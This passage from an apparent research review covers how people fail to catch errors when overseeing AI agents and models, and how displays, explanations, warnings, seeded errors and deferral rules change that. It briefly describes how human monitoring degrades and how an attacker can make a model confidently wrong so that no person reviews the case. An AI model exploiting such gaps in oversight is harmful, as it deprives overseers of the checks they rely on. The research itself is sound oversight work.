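| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. Unlike a radiologist, who has the scan in front of her, these programmers had to work out what might be wrong and then devise a test for it or find it in the code. Asking the agent to "check the code" looked like verification but often left that work undone. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, so thorough checking uses up some of the time the agent saves.

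Participants seldom realised they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so it would be a poor guide to which work needs rechecking. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, those ratings averaged nearly a point higher for the one they fixed.

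A visible failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. It remained after adjusting for task difficulty, which was important because success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Overall, though, people were no better at catching silent defects after seeing an obvious one than before.

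These programmers had more reason to be suspicious than most, because two-thirds of their tasks contained a defect and they saw the results of their first three solutions halfway through. They fixed 28% of silent defects before that feedback and 51% after it, although practice could also explain the improvement. But nothing important depended on the code, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if something had.

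### A process that seems reasonable

Agents that use a web browser pose a similar difficulty, because the user sees an answer and a long record of how the agent reached it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such an agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

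In the second study, people judged an agent's finished answers using different summaries of its work. They identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between the types of summary, so the summaries may not account for the whole gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. Reasonable steps could plausibly mislead them, because an agent can follow a sensible plan but misread a number, and a summary of the plan would not show the mistake.

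The third study compared an ordinary record of the agent's steps with a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence. The counts in the first two rows below were calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
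| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. They caught no more errors with the new display, and were more confident about the ones they missed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this, since a tick appeared even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a modest improvement in catching errors.

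### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these failures will grow. Supervising an agent takes attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing. They contend that prolonged use of AI weakens all three, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They think current agents add to the problem because users must pursue their own goals while judging a stream of actions and explanations that arrives faster than they can read it. They also warn that poor oversight could feed back into the training of later models.

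The claim about overload has good support. Participants in several of these studies skimmed or skipped what the agent showed them, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. The claim about lasting damage is harder to establish. A tester who stops reading after 50 prompts may be tired or bored and may read carefully again the next morning, but rest won't restore a lost ability to judge commands. The colonoscopy studies, which tried to measure that kind of loss in doctors, had mixed results.

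A small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, with 36 people, suggests that losing programming skill would probably make people worse at supervising agents. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. But people who had used agents more were neither better nor worse at fixing the defects. This is slight evidence against the idea that using agents quickly erodes the ability to check them, although a study this small, done at one point in time, could easily miss a gradual decline.

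Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important moments, and employers to rotate supervisors and give them practice at the underlying work. People already miss many errors within a single session, so the case for this support doesn't require proof of permanent skill loss, but it does require evidence that supported supervisors catch more errors. In Grunde-McLaughlin's third study, extra help made people faster and more confident, but they didn't catch more errors.

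## How the display and the review procedure change what people notice

Designers and employers can try to help reviewers catch errors with clearer displays, explanations, warnings, rules about when the reviewer sees the machine's answer, and seeded errors (known errors inserted on purpose). Any of these might raise the hit rate simply by making people object more often, so experimenters have to measure objections to right and wrong outputs separately.

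The earlier reviewer stops 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. Suppose a new display raises her hit rate to 70% and her false-alarm rate to 8.5%. Her sensitivity (d′) is still 1.9, so she has only become more willing to object. In 10,000 decisions with 100 errors, she would stop ten more errors and reject about 345 more right outputs. That could be worthwhile if a missed error is very harmful, but telling her to be more suspicious might have had the same effect. The display would have improved her judgement if it had raised her hit rate to 70% while her false-alarm rate stayed at 5%.

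Overall accuracy can hide the effect of a display or review procedure. One that makes people accept more outputs, both right and wrong, helps when the output is right and hurts when it is wrong, and the two effects may cancel out.

### Explanations

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated each price, and others saw only the price. People who saw the workings of a simple model could predict its prices better, but they didn't follow it more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

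Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), paired people with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either alone. Explanations didn't add to the gain, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the experiment and found that explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

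In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation written by a language model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made little difference to participants' accuracy, but people who saw them followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

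Explanations can also make people override an AI more often. In an experiment described in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, participants read short biographies along with an AI's guess at whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the guess when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words about the job. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

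Some results are more encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen and colleagues gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, along with an AI's answers.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's estimated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
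| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Compared with showing the answer alone, adding probabilities improved people's performance by 7.5 points when the answer was wrong and reduced it by 7.5 points when the answer was right, so people seem to have become more willing to object. The language model's explanations improved performance in both cases, which means they made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

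The same researchers found the opposite pattern on another task. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people doing that task caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes with explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. The differences among the four kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

The difference may lie in how easily people can check an explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues noticed that many earlier experiments had used tasks where explanations could hardly help. Some tasks were so easy that people didn't need an explanation, and in others the explanation was as hard to follow as the task. An explanation is most useful when checking it takes much less work than finding the answer. A route drawn through a maze is much easier to check than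 to find, and the same is true, to some extent, of a logical argument whose premises are all on the page. It isn't true of an explanation of why a student will probably fail a course, which can be sensible even if the student passes.

### Persuasive reasons for rejection

A field experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, shows that explanations can discourage useful overrides. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged 48 real proposals for a health competition. They worked without AI, with a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it.

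Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had AI help, whether or not the AI gave reasons. The reasons made no significant difference on factual criteria, but on criteria that called for personal judgement, screeners followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave them. Experts were as susceptible as other screeners.

Following advice more often would improve decisions if the advice were better than the screener's own judgement. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners with either kind of AI help outperformed those without it, but that adding reasons didn't improve quality further. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the 2026 version instead found that bare recommendations improved decisions and recommendations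 with reasons did not. The researchers attribute this to the loss of "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly rejects bad advice, and describe the reasons as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

The harm came mainly from recommendations to reject. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the 2026 version, reports that the reasons led screeners to pass fewer weak proposals but also to reject substantially more good ones. Overall agreement with the AI didn't reflect this change, because it was roughly 75% with or without reasons, compared with 54% among screeners who never saw the AI's recommendation.

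The study counted a proposal as "good" if a panel of four experts would have passed it. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded, so screeners may sometimes have been right to reject an unusual idea that the panel would have passed. But the funder presumably wanted screeners to apply something like the panel's standard, and showing them the AI's reasons moved them away from it when the AI wrongly recommended rejection.

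In the first version of the paper, screeners who clicked more on the AI's recommendations to fail a proposal on factual grounds were more likely to override them, especially when the recommendation came with reasons. Closer examination may have helped them find mistakes, but screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more to justify their decision.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

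A warning is the easiest of these measures to add. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with a total of 616 people. Participants used advice from a simulated AI to classify pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased, depending on whether the tissue had more dark or light cells. The AI was wrong in ten of the 60 trials in which it gave advice, and all ten pictures had a 60/40 or 40/60 mix of dark and light cells.

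In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct. A third group got no figure. In the other two experiments, the warning was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The last column averages the published error rates for the five other mixes of cells.

| Experiment and group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right |
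|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 1.6% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 1.2% |
| 1: told nothing | 29% | 1.0% |
| 2: warned | 17% | 1.5% |
| 2: not warned | 30% | 1.2% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 1.2% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 0.8% |
| 3: warned, but worked without AI | 4% | 3.0% |

In the first two experiments, people who had a warning followed fewer wrong recommendations and rejected right ones hardly more often, which is what a useful warning should achieve. The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but the warning barely helped while the AI was on.

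Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. Their evidence is weak, because chance could easily have produced the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups. The clearest difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials.

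Vicente and Matute also switched the AI off and had people continue alone. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI without a warning still made the AI's characteristic mistake 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had AI advice. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never had advice. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning protected people, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant either.

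General warnings probably have so little effect because they don't identify which recommendations are wrong. In the first experiment, people who were given no warning already guessed that 22% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%, yet they still followed many of the wrong ones. They needed to look at the cells, since people without AI advice rarely misjudged the samples the AI got wrong.

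In the third experiment, people reviewing the AI made fewer errors than the AI alone but more than people working without it. They made nearly four errors in 60 trials, whether or not they were warned, compared with about two for people working alone and ten for the AI.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

Psychologists use the term *cognitive forcing* for procedures that make a person think before accepting a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom analyse each recommendation and instead rely on a general rule about whether to trust the AI. In an experiment with 199 people, they tested three ways to interrupt this habit. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request.

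These procedures made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations did. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that this trade-off between effectiveness and ratings appears across this line of research, and that such procedures also take more time.

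Making reviewers wait takes a lot of time per error caught when errors are rare. Suppose a 30-second wait raises a reviewer's hit rate from 60% to 70%. Over 10,000 decisions with 100 errors, she would spend about 83 hours waiting to catch ten more errors, or more than eight hours for each. A hospital might accept that to catch missed cancers, but hardly anyone would to catch spelling mistakes. Making people wait only on cases that are likely to be wrong would take much less time.

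People who answer before seeing the machine's output have their own judgement to compare with it, but when the two differ, they still have to work out which is right. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people answered LSAT questions, saw advice from a language model that the researchers had made wrong half the time, and answered again. They followed some wrong advice and ignored some right advice, and got 46.1% right the second time. They would have got about 50% by always copying the advice, and 62.1% by choosing correctly whenever either their first answer or the advice was right.

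Another approach is to show people the arguments for both answers. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions* cites a fact-checking experiment in which arguments for and against a claim made people less likely to accept an AI's wrong verdict. A small trial in *Confirmation bias* had less encouraging results. People who could question a language model got 69% of difficult questions right, those who also saw its arguments for both answers got 73%, and the model alone got 75%.

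### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Looking up the answer independently would seem to be the best check. In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Its accuracy was 75%.

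Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some useful information. But their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, about the same as if they had accepted every answer without the research.

Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a short search by a non-expert may not find a contradiction that exists. Suppose such a search finds nothing against a right answer 90% of the time and nothing against a wrong one 70% of the time. Starting from odds of 3 to 1 that the AI is right, a search that finds nothing should raise them to

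3 × (0.9 / 0.7) ≈ 3.9

The probability that the AI is right then rises from 75% to 79%. Finding a contradiction should lower the odds to 3 × (0.1 / 0.3) = 1, or a probability of 50%. For wrong answers, the occasional large falls should outweigh the frequent small rises, so participants' average confidence should fall on the logarithmic scale the researchers used. It rose instead, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding nothing or read what they found in the AI's favour. Recchia and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

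Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. The list did not improve their accuracy. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions would help a non-expert find the right one. A checklist can mislead people if the system that made the mistake also wrote the checklist.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could question a language model had outperformed both unaided people and the model. On factual questions, people who exchanged fewer messages with the model did better, and those who exchanged none did best. The researchers suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This can raise accuracy when the model answers more questions correctly than they do, but it won't catch the model's errors on questions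 they can't answer themselves. The link between fewer messages and better performance could also arise because harder questions led to longer conversations.

### Seeded errors

Reviewers seldom find out which errors they missed. Airports deal with this through *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener about the artificial threat, whether they reported it or missed it. The airport can estimate what share of threats each screener catches, and screeners see threats far more often than they otherwise would.

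It is hard to measure how much this improves the detection of real threats, because real bombs are very rare and nobody knows how many weapons get past screeners. The best evidence that it could help comes from the laboratory, where Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short periods with many targets and full feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. This offset the caution that rarity causes.

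Seeding therefore causes more false alarms. In the bell-curve model used earlier, with a d′ of 1.9 and both kinds of mistake equally bad, the ideal reviewer stops 7% of errors and rejects 0.04% of right outputs when 1% of outputs are wrong. If an employer adds enough seeded errors to make 2% of outputs wrong, and the reviewer can't tell them from real ones, she does best by stopping about 14% of errors and rejecting 0.14% of right outputs. Among 10,000 real decisions, she would stop about seven more errors and reject about ten more right outputs. This is a gain only if missing an error is worse than rejecting a right output, as it certainly is when the reviewer is looking for bombs.

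The dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial were seeded errors used to test reviewers, and Okoone recommends that companies test their own reviewers in a similar way. These are one-off measurements, and a continuous programme with immediate feedback, like the airports', seems to be largely untried among people who review AI outputs.

An employer who wants to measure a hit rate needs more seeded errors than one might expect. For a hit rate H and a margin of error E, at 95% confidence, the number is

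n = 1.96² × H(1 − H) / E²

If H is about 60% and the employer wants to know it to within 10 percentage points, the number of seeded errors needed, n, is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92. At one seeded error per 100 outputs, a reviewer would have to check about 9,200 outputs. Comparing two displays takes even more, about 356 seeded errors with each display for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%. In Grunde-McLaughlin's comparison of two displays, participants saw 24 wrong answers with each, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

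A team can reach these numbers faster by pooling its results, but then it won't know which members need help. It also needs someone to recheck a sample of the reviewers' rejections, because seeded errors don't measure false alarms. The team also has to remove the seeded errors before they do harm, which is easy with a command that never runs but harder with a false scan result in a real patient's file.

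The result also applies only to errors like the ones the employer planted. Allegheny County could have tested its hotline staff with risk scores that were obviously too high or too low, but before it discovered the database fault, it would have had little reason to plant scores calculated from missing records. Including past failures among the planted errors makes the test more realistic, though the model may still fail in a new way.

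## Letting the machine decide when to ask a person

Even with better displays and seeded errors, the reviewer still has to check every case. Under *deferral*, the system decides most cases and passes the rest to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of Facebook, where an algorithm filtered out obviously unacceptable posts and human moderators screened the others. The reviewer sees fewer cases, and if the system refers the right ones, a larger share of them need her judgment.

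### When a case is worth referring

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and declining has a penalty of c, the program should decline whenever its chance of error is above c. If c is 0.1, for example, the program should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

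Chow's rule gives every declined case the same cost. That is reasonable if an infallible expert decides those cases, but a human reviewer makes mistakes too, and more on some cases than on others. A rule that allows for this compares the two:

refer the case if e(model) > e(person) + c

Here e(model) and e(person) are the chances that the model and the person get this case wrong, and c is the penalty for asking, measured in errors. Mozannar and Sontag prove that leaving c out of the comparison gives the fewest errors, and note that a penalty for asking is easy to add.

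Suppose the model has an 8% chance of error on a case and the reviewer 5%, and the time she spends on it counts as 0.02 of an error. Over 100 such cases, the model would make eight errors, while the reviewer would make five and use time equivalent to two more. The system should therefore refer these cases, which saves the equivalent of one error. If her chance of error were 7%, her total would be nine, so the model should decide, even though she would still be slightly more accurate. Under Chow's rule, with her time valued the same way, the system would refer every case where the model's chance of error was above 2%.

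The two rules differ most on cases the person judges poorly. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a program that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor because the program is uncertain, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the program should decide.

Both rules need accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

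### Learning the rule from past decisions

An organisation rarely knows how likely the model or the person is to be wrong on a given case. Madras and colleagues proposed *learning to defer*, which trains the model together with the rule for referring cases to a person. The training uses records of past cases, each containing the input, the right answer and the person's decision.

Mozannar and Sontag's version adds one output, "defer", to the model's ordinary answers. The model assigns each output a probability p, and training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

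loss = −log p(right answer) − m × log p(defer)

The value of m is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 if she didn't. Training therefore rewards the right answer on every case, and also rewards deferring on cases the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, "defer" scores higher than every answer when the person is more likely to be right than the model. This is the rule above with c set to zero.

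When both parts are trained together, a model with limited data can concentrate on the cases people get wrong. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert who recognised five kinds perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, the system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% when they trained the parts separately. With the full set of training images, the advantage averaged only about one percentage point across experts of varying ability.

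Another test used a reviewer simulated from real people's labels. The simulated reviewer alone was right 95.2% of the time and the combined system 96.3%, but the system referred 48% of the images to the reviewer. The loss did not penalise these referrals. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) identifies a theoretical weakness in losses of this type. Minimising one may not find a combination of model and referral rule that makes no errors, even if such a combination is available.

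The records also reflect the error rates of the people who made them. If a new reviewer has a 7% chance of error where her predecessor had 5%, the case in the worked example should go to the model, but a rule trained on the old records will keep sending it to her. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling records from many decision-makers, since people's habits have a lot in common. A rule trained on pooled records is less affected when one person leaves, but it doesn't fit anyone exactly. More recent work, such as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), studies rules that keep learning as the available experts change.

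A reviewer who can take only a fixed number of cases should get those where the model's chance of error exceeds hers by the most. In the formula, this means raising c until the number of referrals matches her capacity. But a system that handles cases as they arrive has to set c in advance, and difficult cases can arrive together, as they did when a power cut left Waymo's remote staff with more questions than they could answer promptly.

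### What the reviewer sees and what she misses

Suppose again that a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. The system refers 200 of the decisions to a reviewer, and 50 of those are wrong, so the reviewer sees an error rate of 25% instead of 1%. The table uses the 60% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example.

| | She checks all 10,000 | She checks the 200 referred |
|---|---|---|
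| Wrong outputs she sees | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs she stops | 60 | 30 |
| Right outputs she rejects | 495 | about 8 |
| Errors left at the end | 535 | about 78 |

Her hit rate should also be higher, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In the earlier bell-curve example, her best policy would stop about 64% of errors at this prevalence, up from 7% when 1% of outputs are wrong. This assumes she can judge the referred cases as well as any others, but cases that are hard for the model may be hard for her too.

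However, the other 50 errors take effect without anyone looking at them. For these errors, an override fails at the first of its five steps, visibility, so even a perfect reviewer could stop only half of all the errors. By the table's figures, checking everything is better if letting a wrong output through is more than about 16 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That calculation leaves out the extra work of checking 50 times as many cases, and it generously assumes that the reviewer would still catch 60% of errors.

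Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar split in a real task. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. People judged the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of these, compared with 12.3% of all the sentences, so 15% of the sentences contained nearly half of its errors.

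On the referred sentences, a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The people found these sentences harder too, since their majority vote was right on 80.6% of the full set. Referral raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, but about 125 AI errors were in sentences the rule did not refer. The accuracy gain may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on the same sentences.

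### Confident mistakes

The usual estimate of a model's chance of error is its own confidence. This can work for ordinary hard cases, such as a blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog, but it can fail completely on an abnormal input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a program trained only to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains a feature that separated the two animals in training, because it never had to learn what distinguishes animals from aeroplanes.

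An attacker can aim for the same result by searching for an alteration that makes the model confident in a wrong answer. The referral rule then classifies the case as routine, so no person reviews it.

A detector of unusual inputs could refer those inputs to a person however confident the model is in its answer. But many detectors rely on the same model. Some measure how uncertain its answer is, and others measure how far its internal representation of the input is from its representations of the training examples. If the model represents an unfamiliar object much as it represents a familiar one, both kinds will miss it.

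Researchers often set a detector to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, then count how many unusual ones it accepts. Across 14 image-recognition models, Li and colleagues found that detectors based on the model's uncertainty accepted an average of over 60% of unusual images. The result depends heavily on how unusual the images are. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) gives the following figures for the energy score, a common detector that combines a model's raw outputs into one number.

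| Collection of unusual images | Similarity to the training images | Unusual images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 71% |
| NINCO | Near | 52% |
| Textures | Far | 47% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 28% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 13% |

Other recent detectors also perform poorly on the nearer collections. With one image-recognition model, the four methods compared in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) accepted between 75% and 83% of the SSB-hard images. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model trained on both images and text, accepted 61% of the NINCO images.

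These detectors would also give a reviewer many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were unusual and as hard to detect as the SSB-hard images, the energy score would flag 29 of them along with 495 ordinary inputs. About one flag in 18 would be for an unusual input, and 71 unusual inputs would go unflagged.

Training a model on examples that fit none of its categories helps it set aside unfamiliar inputs only if those inputs resemble the examples. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of neither. It then correctly set aside bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Larger models detect more unusual inputs, but detection improves slowly with size. Even with the largest model tested, a detector trained on the unusual images themselves could not fully separate them from ordinary ones.

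A model can give a correct output for an unfamiliar input. In one of Li's tests, a language model accepted over 95% of sentence pairs from an unfamiliar collection, but the task was the same kind as in its training data, so the model may have answered many of them correctly. The image tests are more worrying because none of the model's labels was correct for the objects shown.

Confidence can also be a poor guide on more familiar kinds of question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with people recruited online on questions about knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for referring questions to people reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions. A perfect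 rule would have gained about 85, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions.

The rule did worst at finding cases of deception or sabotage, where supervision might matter most. On three sets of questions about spotting them, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet in two of these sets, people tended to recognise manipulation and patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the model tended to recognise technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. The study by Xu and colleagues was far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points. It also used a small model and people without special training, so experts or a better signal than confidence might help more.

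### Using disagreement instead of confidence

If a person and an AI judge a case separately, their disagreement can reveal an error even when the AI is confident. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied one such procedure, the *hybrid confirmation tree*. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer.

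The researchers used ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and hotel reviews. They calculated how the tree would have performed with every possible pair of people. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets than one person shown the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

If everyone's errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

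h × a + h² × (1 − a) + h × (1 − h) × a

where h is the accuracy of each person and a that of the AI. The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the second person agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. When h and a are both 80%, the tree is right 89.6% of the time.

Real errors are not independent, which limits how well the tree catches the AI's mistakes. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

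| | Second person decided independently | First person decided after seeing the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, and its answer accepted | 71% | 34% |
| AI wrong, and its answer rejected | 47% | 80% |

The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and people who saw its advice seldom changed their minds. But the tree was worse than ordinary advice for overriding a faulty AI. On the cases that the AI got wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. All the decisions had two possible answers, so with advice, a person who disagreed with a wrong AI was already right and only had to keep her answer. In the tree, the second person had to work out the answer from the beginning, often on a case that people also found hard.

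The tree also takes more work, because someone has to judge every case and between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for this second role. But the tree can still be less accurate than a very accurate AI alone. By their formula, if the AI is right 99% of the time and each person 90%, the tree would make 118 errors in 10,000 decisions, compared with 100 for the AI alone.

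### When to automate and when to assist

A designer can also choose what to show the person on the cases she receives. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) studied this choice with people checking whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. With each statement, they saw a probability from GPT-4o that it was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true.

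People overrode the AI too often when it was confident. They would have done better by following it when its probability that a statement was true was below 0.33 or above 0.69. Between those values, they did better than the AI, with 62% accuracy when its probability was 0.5. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when it was certain the statement was true than when its probability was 0.5.

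Participants mistakenly overrode the AI mainly because they were overconfident. They weighted the AI's evidence fairly well but gave their own evidence far too much weight, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The radiologists in Agarwal and Moehring's earlier study had given the AI's evidence too little weight.

In the second stage, the researchers tested several arrangements on new participants.

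| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people worked better than giving people help with all of them. It also reduced the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they received made no significant difference, probably because people learn little from a probability near 0.5.

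The case for referral weakened when Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The best rule would refer 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%. Most of the remaining referrals would be borderline cases on which people were barely better than the AI. This prediction assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

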